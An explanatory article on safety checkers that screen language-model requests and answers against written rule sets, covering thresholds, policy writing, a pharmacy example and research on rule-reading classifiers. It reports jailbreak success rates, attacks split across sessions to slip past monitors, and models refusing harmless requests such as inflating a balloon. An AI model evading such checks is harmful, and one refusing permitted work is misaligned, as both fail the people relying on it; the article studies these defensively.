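# Checking a language model's answers against written rules: how a second safety pass works and where it fails

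## What a second safety pass is and why it was added

A second safety pass is a check that a developer places around a language model to supplement its training. Models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude learn in training to decline certain requests, such as requests for help making a chemical weapon. This trained refusal can fail, so large developers also run a separate system, called a checker, beside the model it protects, called the guarded model. The checker compares requests or answers with a rule set (also called a policy or a constitution), which lists in ordinary language what the guarded model may and may not supply. The developer can then block whatever the checker flags, send it elsewhere or set it aside for review.

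### One request, start to finish

Suppose a pharmacology student gives Claude Fable 5.2, a model made by Anthropic, a paper on snake venom and asks how to redesign one of the toxins as a drug for high blood pressure. The question is legitimate, since scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses this case to show how hard it is to tell good biology from dangerous biology.

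The guarded model might decline the request itself, but a checker may well act first. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for users, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) run on every request to Fable. They check everything the model reads, so a passage in the uploaded paper can trigger a block even if the student's own sentence would not. The subjects they cover include toxicology and molecular design. The system will probably run the same request again on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, as a fallback. It then shows the student a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Opus 5 has its own safety checks, which may also block the request.

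Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning and gives no substitute answer. Some blocks come before a reply begins and others partway through it. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the company sorted cybersecurity prompts to the earlier Fable 5 into ones the model should allow, monitor or block. At the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback.

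### Why trained refusal was not enough

A language model's refusals and answers come from the same network, so a prompt that changes how the network interprets a request can also change whether it refuses. A prompt that gets a system to give what its safeguards are meant to withhold is called a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with classifiers around it, a reduction of about 95%. The 86% figure does not reflect ordinary use, because Anthropic included many of the most effective attacks then known.

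Models have since become much harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice of prompts may slightly favor the newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that attacker models wrote the prompts in a fixed jailbreak set to break earlier GPT models. Attackers can also try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 60% chance of producing at least one success. This is a rough estimate because real attempts are not independent: many fail for the same reason, and attackers learn from failure.

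OpenAI ran the system card's jailbreak tests without its production safeguards and treats refusal as one of several layers of protection. Another layer helps only to the extent that it fails on different prompts from the others. Suppose the model complies with one attack in ten and the checker misses one in ten. One attack in a hundred gets past both if their failures are independent, but one in ten does if the same attacks defeat both. OpenAI therefore trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

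A second pass also has a more practical advantage, which is that a developer can change a checker without changing the model. For example, Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 and, with some safeguards lifted for vetted cyber defenders, as Claude Mythos 5. Trained refusal is somewhat adjustable too, since OpenAI has trained Astra to have a stricter refusal boundary that OpenAI can switch on for accounts it considers risky.

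### Where the check sits

A checker can look at the request, at the answer while the model is writing it, or at the conversation once it is over. Blocking a request saves the computation needed to write an answer, but checking only requests misses the harmful answers that harmless questions can get. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that recommends stealing one from a zoo. Their checker, built at Meta, marks the question safe and the reply unsafe. Inan and colleagues made judging requests and judging answers separate tasks because users mostly ask for things and models mostly supply them. The moderation tools they reviewed did not separate the two.

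Chat systems display an answer as the model writes it, so a check on the answer has to run at the same time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that scores the text after every token (a word or piece of a word) and stops the answer once the score crosses a set limit. For higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI uses classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word. If they detect a worrying pattern, the display pauses while a separate check determines whether to block the answer or resume it. Some answers look harmful only when read with the request. In January 2026 Anthropic described an exchange classifier that reads the two together, replacing its separate request and answer checks.

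A check that runs after a conversation has finished can't withhold the answer, but it can take more time and find patterns that no single message shows. OpenAI, for example, plans for users who might split a harmful project into steps that are each permissible and spread them over several sessions or accounts. Anthropic runs offline classifiers that are more powerful than its real-time ones. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) also describes condensing individual exchanges into summaries and searching those for account-level misuse. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that run across many requests. An account found to be misused may receive a warning, face tighter blocking, lose access to some capabilities or, in serious cases, be banned.

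### How developers build a checker

A traditional checker works with fixed categories. People label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy, and a classifier learns to tell them apart. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier is never shown the policy. It has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common. When the policy changes, the developer must retrain the classifier.

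A rule-reading checker receives the text of the rules each time it judges. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download, takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict and its reasoning. Developers can change a rule by editing the text. This kind of checking takes time and computing power, and in some launches OpenAI has devoted as much as 16% of total compute to safety reasoning. Reading the rules also doesn't guarantee better judgement, as OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

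A rule-trained classifier combines written rules with conventional training. A language model uses the rules to write many example prompts and answers, and the classifier learns from these, so it doesn't need the rules when it classifies text.

Deployed systems mix these methods. Astra first uses a fast classifier to determine only whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model, similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, places the answer in a written taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the taxonomy rates it high-risk.

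### From training principles to run-time rules

Written rules entered this field as a training method. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to make a model harmless without collecting tens of thousands of human judgements about harm, too many for anyone to read through and summarise, so they wrote roughly ten principles instead. They gave a model trained only to be helpful prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, then had it criticise each reply against a principle and rewrite it. They repeated this for several rounds with principles drawn at random, and trained the model on the final rewrites. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers under the principles, and its choices supplied the reward signal for further training. The method used the principles only during training and added no separate checker for the model's answers to users.

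Bai and colleagues chose the word "constitution" partly to emphasize that anyone who deploys a general AI system picks some principles to govern it, even if those principles stay hidden.

A year later, Llama Guard moved the written rules to run time. Inan and colleagues trained a small language model on prompts and answers from a set of 13,997 that Meta's in-house testers had labelled under six categories, including violence and hate, criminal planning, and suicide and self-harm. The model receives the categories as part of its input and returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the category violated. To train the model to use the list in its input, the researchers sometimes deleted the category that an example violated and changed the correct label to "safe". Users could then substitute other categories without retraining, though the model had been trained on only one taxonomy. From 2025 Anthropic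 used rule sets to generate training data for its classifiers, and OpenAI released the rule-reading method it had developed for internal use.

Because of this history, Anthropic now uses "constitution" for two quite different documents. One is Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes at length the values and character that the company wants its models to have and is used in training. The earlier version was a list of standalone principles, while the one published in January 2026 mostly explains reasons and keeps firm prohibitions for a few especially high-stakes matters. The other document is the rule set behind a classifier, which sorts content into allowed and disallowed. In Anthropic's example, recipes for mustard are allowed, but recipes for mustard gas are not.

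Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules for the model itself. But they grant that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and leave less room for manipulation, and that they make most sense where errors are severe. A checker for weapons content fits that description fairly well, which may be why Anthropic moved the model's constitution away from lists but kept writing the checker's constitution as a list. Calling the checker's constitution a "rule set" avoids confusing the two.

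### False positives, misses and the threshold

Whatever its rules, a checker can make two kinds of error. It can flag permitted content (a false positive) or pass forbidden content (a miss).

| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Forbidden content** | Correct flag | Miss |
| **Permitted content** | False positive | Correct pass |

Many checkers produce a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the system acts. No threshold completely separates permitted from forbidden content, because their scores overlap. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, so their questions can closely resemble an attacker's. Lowering the threshold catches more forbidden content but also flags more permitted content, and raising it does the reverse.

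In an invented example, 100 of a million exchanges are forbidden. At a high threshold, the checker catches 70 of them and also flags 200 permitted exchanges. At a lower threshold, it catches 95 and flags 5,000 permitted exchanges. Lowering the threshold prevents 25 misses but adds 4,800 false positives, so it is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 192 times the harm of a false positive. That would be hard to argue for rude language, but it is easy to argue for help with a biological weapon. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it launched Fable 5 with a block on almost all biology queries.

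A checker whose scores overlap less can reduce both errors at once. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the rule set for Fable 5's biology classifier to describe benign uses in much more detail, and had retrained the classifier on new examples. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. The company gave no matching figure for misses, saying only that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research content (research that can serve good or harmful ends). It is therefore hard to tell how much of the drop came from the classifier getting better at telling harmful content from benign content, and how much came from it becoming more lenient.

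Developers can also make false positives less harmful to users. With fallback, the student with the snake-venom paper gets an answer from a weaker model instead of none. With escalation, as in the system that Anthropic described in January 2026, the first stage passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier instead of refusing them, so it can flag many harmless ones without any user noticing.

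## How the rules are written

Rule sets vary widely in length. *PL-Guard* (2026), which describes a checker that combines a language model with formal logic, includes a three-sentence policy. Under this policy, the model should answer safe requests helpfully, refuse requests for harmful instructions, and not refuse benign requests just because they mention a dangerous topic. Social media companies write much longer policies. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues counted about 3,000 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and about 26,000 in Meta's. Only 1,854 of Meta's words describe the categories of forbidden content. About 21,000 explain how to apply them, and the rest give reasons.

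### The parts of a rule set

In October 2025 OpenAI published advice on writing policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, its downloadable rule-reading checker. It prepared the advice with ROOST, a maker of open-source safety tools. In OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a policy has four sections:

- **Instructions** state the checker's task and how it should answer.
- **Definitions** fix the meaning of key terms.
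- **Criteria** describe what violates the policy and what doesn't.
- **Examples** show four to six short cases close to the boundary, some forbidden and some permitted, each with its correct label.

OpenAI advises authors to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", which can confuse the checker and cause false positives. If two rules might conflict, the author should state which takes precedence. The policy should also provide a way to send truly ambiguous cases to a person.

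The person who writes the rules also chooses the form of the verdict. A bare 0 or 1 is quickest, but adding the number of the broken rule lets a developer track which rules cause the flags. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-safeguard reasons more carefully when it also has to give a short explanation, and often catches details it misses with simpler formats. OpenAI recommends stating the format twice, near the top of the policy and again just before the examples.

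The guide includes a sample policy on spam, which sorts content into allowed, likely spam, high-risk spam and malicious spam. Each item gets two labels, one for any spam it contains and one for any spam it asks for. For example, a request to write a sales message with ten links contains no spam but asks for some, so it passes on the first label and fails on the second.

Even this sample has a gap, because its levels are numbered 0, 2, 3 and 4, but its instruction for unclear cases is to lower the severity by one. An unclear case at level 2 would therefore drop to level 1, which the policy doesn't define.

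### Four rules for a pharmacy chatbot

Suppose an online pharmacy in Europe runs a chatbot and wants a checker to apply four rules to its answers. The chatbot gives no personal dose for prescription medicine. It may repeat the printed dose for over-the-counter medicine. It gives no dosing advice for children under 12. In a suspected poisoning it must give the emergency number, whatever the other rules say. Following OpenAI's structure, the checker might receive them like this:

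```
INSTRUCTIONS
Judge the chatbot's latest answer in the context of the conversation.
Return a label, a rule number and a one-sentence explanation.
1 = violates. 0 = does not violate. REVIEW = send to a pharmacist.
```

The rules define a dose as how much of a medicine to take, how often or for how long. A personal dose is one chosen or adjusted for the individual user, and a printed dose is the one on the package for people aged 12 and over. An over-the-counter medicine is one sold without a prescription. Suspected poisoning means that someone may have taken too much of a medicine or come into contact with a harmful substance. The emergency number is 112.

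An answer falls under "VIOLATES (1)" if it gives a personal dose of a prescription medicine (R1), gives any dose for a child under 12, even one on the package (R3), or leaves out the emergency number in a suspected poisoning (R4).

Rule R2 describes answers that do not violate the rules, which are labelled 0. It covers answers that repeat the printed dose of an over-the-counter medicine, explain a medicine's purpose, side effects or storage, or tell the user to ask a pharmacist or doctor.

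PRIORITY
R4 overrides every other rule. R3 overrides R2.

UNCLEAR CASES
If you cannot tell whether a medicine needs a prescription,
return REVIEW.

OUTPUT
Label, rule number, one sentence of reasons.

EXAMPLES
An adult asks about a prescribed blood-pressure tablet.
  The answer says to take two instead of one.    -> 1, R1
An adult asks how to store the same tablet.
  The answer says to keep it dry.                -> 0
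An adult asks how much over-the-counter painkiller to take.
  The answer repeats the printed dose.           -> 0, R2
A parent asks the same about a child of 8.
  The answer repeats the printed dose.           -> 1, R3
A parent says a child of 3 has swallowed some tablets.
  The answer says to ask a pharmacist.           -> 1, R4
The same parent writes again.
  The answer says to call 112 now.               -> 0, R4
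```

The priority section settles two conflicts. The first is between R2, which permits the printed dose, and R3, which forbids any dose for a young child. Without an order between them, the checker could either allow or reject an answer that gives the printed dose to the parent of the 8-year-old. The second arises when a child has just swallowed tablets, because telling the user to ask a pharmacist is normally fine but isn't enough in that case.

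An answer breaks R4 by leaving out the number, so blocking it would leave the parent without an answer or the number. When the checker reports a violation of R4, the pharmacy's system should instead display a fixed message containing the number.

The wording of each rule matters as much as the order. Here is R3 as a busy author might first write it, beside the version above:

| Vague | Repaired |
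|---|---|
| The chatbot should generally avoid dosing advice for young children. | Gives any dose for a child under 12, even one on the package. |

"Generally" implies exceptions without naming any. "Young" sets no age, so the rule might or might not cover a 10-year-old. "Dosing advice" leaves open whether reading out the package counts as advice, which is probably the question parents will raise most often. The repaired version removes all three ambiguities in about the same number of words. *BabelSafe* (2026), which tests checkers in many languages, uses a model to extract rules from official safety policies, and its prompt includes the same requirement: "Avoid vague or abstract language; be specific and actionable."

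Writing rules this precisely is hard, and the pharmacy's draft still doesn't cover some cases, such as a user who wants help reading the dose on a prescription label. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) observes that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into exact rules, which can lead to gaps, inconsistent enforcement or overly broad filtering. OpenAI released ready-made policies on six subjects, including dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods, for developers to adapt.

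A language model can also write the first draft of the rules. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes a system that starts from a short description of a subject, searches the web and compiles rules from what it finds. In a test on five subjects, two small models moderated content better with these rules than with a bare definition or a set of labelled examples. In several subjects, the drafts were competitive with expert-written policy sections.

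### How long the rules should be

The pharmacy policy is about 450 tokens long. OpenAI's early testing suggested that gpt-oss-safeguard works best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, though it can give reasonable results with about 10,000. A policy that is too short lacks detail, and one that is too long may confuse the model. Putting several policies in one prompt also reduced accuracy slightly but meaningfully, so OpenAI suggests compressing each one to between 300 and 600 tokens.

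Majumdar and colleagues tested how the level of detail in a written policy affects the way models label posts. They gave several models different versions of Bluesky's policy, from bare descriptions of each category to the full text, and compared the results with their own labels on 1,000 random posts. Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' detailed rules, so the researchers used those of Hive, whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels automatically. With bare descriptions, the models flagged far more posts than the human reviewers did. Adding the detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of posts flagged and raised the models' F1 scores by up to 25%. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of forbidden content caught. Adding the reasons behind the policy to these details made the models flag slightly more posts.

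The full text is several times OpenAI's recommended length. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Majumdar and colleagues tested other models on social media posts and OpenAI gave no figures to support its recommendation. Together they suggest that an author with limited space should cover exceptions and borderline cases before general principles. Longer rules also slow the check somewhat. One model handled about 49 posts with images per minute using the full policy, compared with 61 using bare descriptions.

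A model may also barely use large parts of a long policy. Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, cautions that a policy in a prompt can't fully control a model's behavior. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to cite the rules behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had already flagged, each model left about half of the 177 rules uncited. Some of those rules may not have applied to any post in the sample, so the figure doesn't prove that the models ignored them.

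### Why permitted content needs its own list

A list of forbidden content doesn't define what is allowed. Anthropic therefore wrote two lists, one of harmful content and one of harmless content, for a classifier meant to detect help with chemical weapons. The harmless list is long and mostly mundane. It includes "Discussing the chemistry of cooking and baking", the chemistry of soap and fireworks, and laboratory safety procedures. It also includes very basic or vague information about chemical weapons, so whether content is allowed depends on its level of detail as well as its subject.

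Other entries have nothing to do with chemistry. Some use technical-sounding words in their everyday sense, such as "Increasing concentration when working". Others are harmful, such as insider trading and creating a fake ID, but Anthropic counted them as harmless for this classifier because it was meant to detect only chemical weapons content. Without such entries, a classifier might learn to flag anything that sounds criminal.

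To measure the effect of the harmless list, Anthropic trained classifiers with and without the examples generated from it. Both versions also learned from the same fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. Including the list improved robustness against jailbreaks by more than 40%. The list helps catch forbidden content because it lets developers set a lower threshold for blocking. A classifier that hasn't learned what harmless chemistry looks like may give high scores to questions about soap. Developers then have to raise the threshold to let those questions through, which lets more attacks through as well.

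Anthropic also removed one group of entries at a time: harmless chemistry, harmless subjects outside chemistry, and harmful subjects outside chemistry. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the one that checks answers, and no single group mattered most for both classifiers.

Anthropic calls permitted categories essential for limiting over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests. Its direct evidence for this is more limited than its evidence on jailbreaks. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found topics that a classifier blocked too often, added them to the harmless list and retrained the classifier. This reduced false positives, but they did not report by how much. The August 2026 rewrite of Fable 5's biology rules followed the same approach by describing benign uses more fully.

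Exceptions within a rule have a similar effect on a smaller scale, and models don't always give them the same weight. When the two models in Majumdar and colleagues' study disagreed about whether a post was rude or safe, the one that called it rude more often cited the definition of rudeness, while the other cited the exceptions. *AdaGuard* (2026), which studies checkers that explain their verdicts, scores explanations partly on whether the checker identifies every relevant exception and decides whether it applies. A generic account of safety that could fit any policy gets a low score.

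### Grading knowledge that helps both attackers and defenders

The pharmacy's rules mostly depend on facts that a conversation can supply, such as a child's age. Cybersecurity is harder, because a defender testing a company's network and a criminal breaking into it may ask for exactly the same thing. In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories that Claude Fable 5's classifiers use for such requests:

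| Category | Examples | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Anthropic aims to block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorized attacks that test a system's defenses), writing exploits | Anthropic blocks it until it can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Anthropic allows many requests but blocks a large fraction |
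| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analyzing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Anthropic doesn't intend to block it, and treats any blocks as likely false positives |

Anthropic sets the rules by comparing how much each activity helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as ways of evading antivirus software, but Anthropic judges that attackers gain far more from them. The blocks on low-risk requests are a deliberate safety margin around the more dangerous categories. Fraud, cheating in games and solving CAPTCHAs fall outside these rules, although separate classifiers cover some of these subjects. When the classifiers block a cybersecurity request to Fable, Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback instead of Opus 5.

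The line between high-risk and low-risk searches for software flaws moves over time. Anthropic puts a search in the high-risk category if other widely available models couldn't easily find the same flaws, and otherwise in the low-risk category. A checker can't determine this from the request alone, and the answer changes whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. Anthropic therefore has to keep revising the rule or its examples, even if its own view of the danger stays the same.

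For high-risk requests, Anthropic says whether the work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorization. Better-worded rules can't establish either, since anyone can type that they have permission. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* checks identities instead. Since October 2026 it has offered three levels of access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but not to Fable. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, and is open to individuals. Red Team Access, for organizations only, adds authorized penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access covers testing of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. The same request can be forbidden on one account and permitted on another. At every level, Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks,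 mass destruction of data and any request that states a malicious purpose.

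## Checkers that read the rules each time they judge

A developer can use a general-purpose language model as a checker by giving it the rules and the conversation to judge. Anthropic makes some of its classifiers by giving Claude models instructions, and others by training Claude models further for the task.

### One pharmacy answer, step by step

Suppose a customer tells the online pharmacy's chatbot that her 10-year-old daughter has a headache. The chatbot suggests rest and water. Two messages later she asks for the usual dose of an over-the-counter painkiller, and the chatbot repeats the dose on the package, which is for people aged 12 and over. The check might then run like this:

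1. The pharmacy's software puts together the policy (R1 to R4, with definitions, priorities and examples) and the whole conversation, including the new answer.
2. The checker writes out its reasoning. The answer gives a dose, and the medicine needs no prescription, so R2 would permit it. But the first message mentions a daughter of 10. R3 forbids any dose for a child under 12, and the policy ranks R3 above R2.
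3. The checker returns its verdict in the format the policy asks for: label 1, rule R3, and a sentence saying that the answer gives a package dose for a 10-year-old.
4. The pharmacy's software acts on the label. It withholds the answer, shows a message telling the customer to ask a pharmacist, and records the rule number.

The verdict depends on a fact from earlier in the conversation, so a checker given only the last question and answer would have returned 0. When the checker gets a case wrong, a pharmacist can also read its written reasoning to see whether it overlooked the daughter or applied the rules in the wrong order. This works only if the reasoning reflects how the model reached its verdict.

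### How OpenAI built and tested gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, by further training its general-purpose gpt-oss models. The larger version has 117 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and uses 5.1 billion of them at a time. According to OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, it fits on a single H100 data-centre graphics processor. The smaller version has 21 billion parameters and responds faster. Developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. OpenAI intends the raw reasoning for developers and safety staff and advises against showing it to general users.

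The approach comes from an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI gave a model policies and content to label, and rewarded it when its judgements matched those of human experts. The model learned to reason from the text of a policy to a verdict. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict rules and uses a lot of computing power for the check, then adjusts the rules as it learns what the risks are in practice.

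OpenAI compared gpt-oss-safeguard with Safety Reasoner, the original gpt-oss models and gpt-5-thinking, a larger general reasoning model that OpenAI has since superseded. In an internal test, each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it labelled the content correctly under all of them. This standard is demanding because a checker that is right 90% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, gets all five right only 59% of the time. Safety Reasoner and both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard beat gpt-5-thinking and the original gpt-oss models.

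The results on public data were closer. On a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022, gpt-oss-safeguard scored slightly higher than every other model, though its lead over Safety Reasoner was not statistically significant. On ToxicChat, a set of real users' questions to a chatbot, it scored slightly below both Safety Reasoner and gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI used a short prompt adapted from its policies for that test. The clearest gain came on OpenAI's own test, which is probably more similar than the public datasets to the labelling tasks gpt-oss-safeguard was trained on.

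These comparisons leave out dedicated classifiers trained on large sets of well-labeled examples, which can still do better. The examples probably show where the boundary lies in many cases that a policy of a few hundred words doesn't cover. OpenAI suggests taking the time to train a dedicated classifier for more complex risks. It recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when a harm is new or changing, the developer has too few training examples, the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, or a good explanation matters more than speed.

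Speed is a constraint because the checker has to write its reasoning before it gives a verdict. OpenAI reduces the computation partly by having a fast classifier pick out the content for review, as it does with Astra. Anthropic has studied a similar arrangement, in which a lightweight filter removes inputs that are almost certainly safe. If the filter sends 5 in every 100 messages to the checker, the computation spent on reasoning falls by about 95%. But anything the filter wrongly removes is never checked against the written rules, so OpenAI uses filters that catch nearly everything relevant, even if they also pass on much that is harmless.

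OpenAI also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner alongside the conversation so the user doesn't have to wait. OpenAI can still intervene if the check finds something unsafe, but by then the user may have read part of the answer. Rule-trained classifiers, such as those Anthropic described in January 2026, avoid this problem because they learn from the rules in advance.

### Whether a checker uses the rules it reads

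Editing the rules changes a checker's behaviour only if the checker bases its verdict on them. A model that has seen many examples of harmful content might instead flag whatever looks harmful, largely regardless of the rules. On most content both methods give the same verdict, so an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the difference.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, used a more direct test. They took content that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the list, and checked whether the verdict changed to "safe", as it should. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict 64% of the time, and 82% of the time when it could reason in writing first. DynaGuard-8B, a larger model that other researchers had trained to apply users' own rules, did so only 36% of the time. Leniency can inflate these rates, since a checker that seldom flags anything will also seldom flag content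 once the rule is gone. Even so, 36% is a poor result for a checker meant to follow custom rules. If the pharmacy dropped R3 because a children's pharmacist now approved those answers, a checker like this might well keep blocking them.

The researchers also reordered the rules, which shouldn't affect the verdict, and DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. Qwen3-4B with written reasoning was the most consistent of the four models tested, but it gave the same verdict only 89% of the time.

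In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) offer an explanation for why specialised training can make this worse. They trained Qwen3 models to answer only whether a conversation involved a cyberattack. The models then began to flag chemical harm and misinformation too, although the question still mentioned only cyberattacks. When the researchers changed the question to "is the user French?", the models kept answering yes for the harmful cyber conversations, though they had answered correctly before the training. The models had inferred the task from the training examples and stopped relying on the prompt.

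Martin and Roger largely fixed both faults by adding general instruction-following training after the classification training, though this slightly lowered accuracy on the original task. It seems wise for anyone who adopts a rule-reading checker to repeat the deletion test on their own policy, since a high score on someone else's benchmark doesn't show that the checker will respond to edits to that policy.

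### Latent Policy Guardrail: reasoning without writing it out

Written reasoning made Qwen3-4B more responsive to the rules, but increased the average time it took to judge an item from about a quarter of a second to 8.4 seconds. Li and colleagues designed Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG) to keep most of the benefit while taking less time.

A language model that reasons in writing produces one token at a time and uses each one as input for the next. LPG reasons without writing words, by feeding an adjusted version of the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, straight back in as the next input. It does this ten times, four to work out what the user wants and six to work out which rules apply. It then writes only "safe", or "unsafe" with the numbers of the broken rules.

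Nobody can write down the right internal states by hand, so the researchers derived them from written reasoning. They gave a larger model, Qwen3-32B, about 40,000 examples with their correct verdicts and had it write an analysis of each. They then trained LPG, which is built on Qwen3-4B, so that its internal state at the start of the verdict matched the state produced by reading the full analysis. Without this step, accuracy fell by nearly 20 percentage points. They also trained LPG to reconstruct a summary of the analysis from the ten hidden steps, which discourages it from filling those steps with numbers unrelated to the rules. To stop it from memorising a fixed list, they gave almost every example its own selection of rules in a random order.

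Across two benchmarks, LPG averaged 84.5% accuracy and an F1 score of 77.9%, and took about 0.75 seconds per item. Qwen3-4B with written reasoning averaged 71.1% and 64.6%, so LPG was both more accurate and about 11 times faster. But LPG had also trained on examples from the same sources as the benchmarks, and Qwen3-4B had no such preparation. Li and colleagues provide a fairer comparison on the harder benchmark, DynaBench, using versions of their own system:

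| Version | Accuracy on DynaBench |
|---|---|
| No reasoning before the verdict | 68.1% |
| Ten hidden steps | 72.2% |
| Full written reasoning | 73.1% |

The hidden steps recovered about four-fifths of the gain from reasoning, and the check ran nearly five times faster than with full written reasoning. This is good evidence that the method saves time, but weaker evidence that LPG is a good checker. LPG scored an F1 of 58.8% on DynaBench, whose items have about 14 rules on average and up to 91, compared with 96.9% on the easier benchmark, where a single rule decides each case. On a third benchmark, which it had not trained on, LPG scored 77.9%, while GPT-4o, an older general model, scored 87.8%.

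LPG also explains less of its decision. For the 10-year-old, it would return "unsafe, policy 3" and nothing about the daughter. The pharmacy could count how often LPG reports each rule being broken, but if LPG passed the answer by mistake, nobody could read its reasoning to find out why.

### PL-Guard: turning the rules into logic

PL-Guard, published in August 2026, takes the opposite approach and makes more of the reasoning visible. An ordinary rule-reading checker decides what is true of the conversation and what the rules imply about it at the same time. PL-Guard uses a language model only for the first decision. It makes the second with ProbLog, a programming language for logical rules whose facts may be uncertain.

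The developer first translates the policy into ProbLog, which needs doing only once. Rule R3 from the pharmacy could become a single line:

```
breaks_R3 :- gives_dose, for_child_under_12.
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and", so an answer breaks R3 if it gives a dose and the dose is for a child under 12. At run time, a language model receives the conversation and a description of each fact, and answers True or False. PL-Guard divides the probability the model gives to "True" by the total it gives to both words, and uses the result as the probability of the fact. If the model gives 0.56 to "True" and 0.24 to "False", the fact has a probability of 0.56 ÷ 0.80 = 0.70.

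ProbLog then combines the facts. For two facts joined by "and", it multiplies their probabilities, treating them as independent. With PL-Guard's usual threshold of 0.5, three invented sets of estimates for the painkiller answer would give these results:

| What the model makes of the conversation | Gives a dose | For a child under 12 | Breaks R3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It connects the question with the daughter | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.665 | Refuse or rewrite |
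| It overlooks the daughter | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.285 | Pass |
| It is fairly sure of both facts | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | Pass |

In the last row, each fact is probably true, yet the answer passes because multiplying the probabilities gives a smaller number. A rule with more conditions is therefore harder to trigger, unless the developer lowers the threshold to compensate. *PL-Guard* also acknowledges that its probabilities are uncalibrated, so facts with a score of 0.70 may not be true 70% of the time.

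A long policy creates the opposite problem. If eight independent rules each had a 10% chance of being broken, the chance that at least one was broken would be 57%. That would be enough to block the answer, even though it is unlikely to break any given rule. PL-Guard avoids this by acting on the probability for the rule most likely to be broken, instead of the combined probability.

PL-Guard can also correct a refusal. In one test, a model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. PL-Guard estimated a probability of 0.867 that the model had refused and 0.621 that the request was benign. The product is about 0.54, so PL-Guard prompted the model to answer, and it did. If one rule indicates harm and another indicates a needless refusal, the harm rule takes priority.

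The researchers tested the method on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which sound dangerous. They used it to guard Phi-3, a fairly small Microsoft model, and had a separate model grade the final answers.

| Method | Harmful answers to unsafe prompts | Refused or limited answers to safe prompts | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model alone | 22.0% | 2.0% | 12 |
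| Rules added to the guarded model's prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% | 15 |
| Ordinary rule-reading checker | 6.0% | 5.2% | 33 |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% | 30 |

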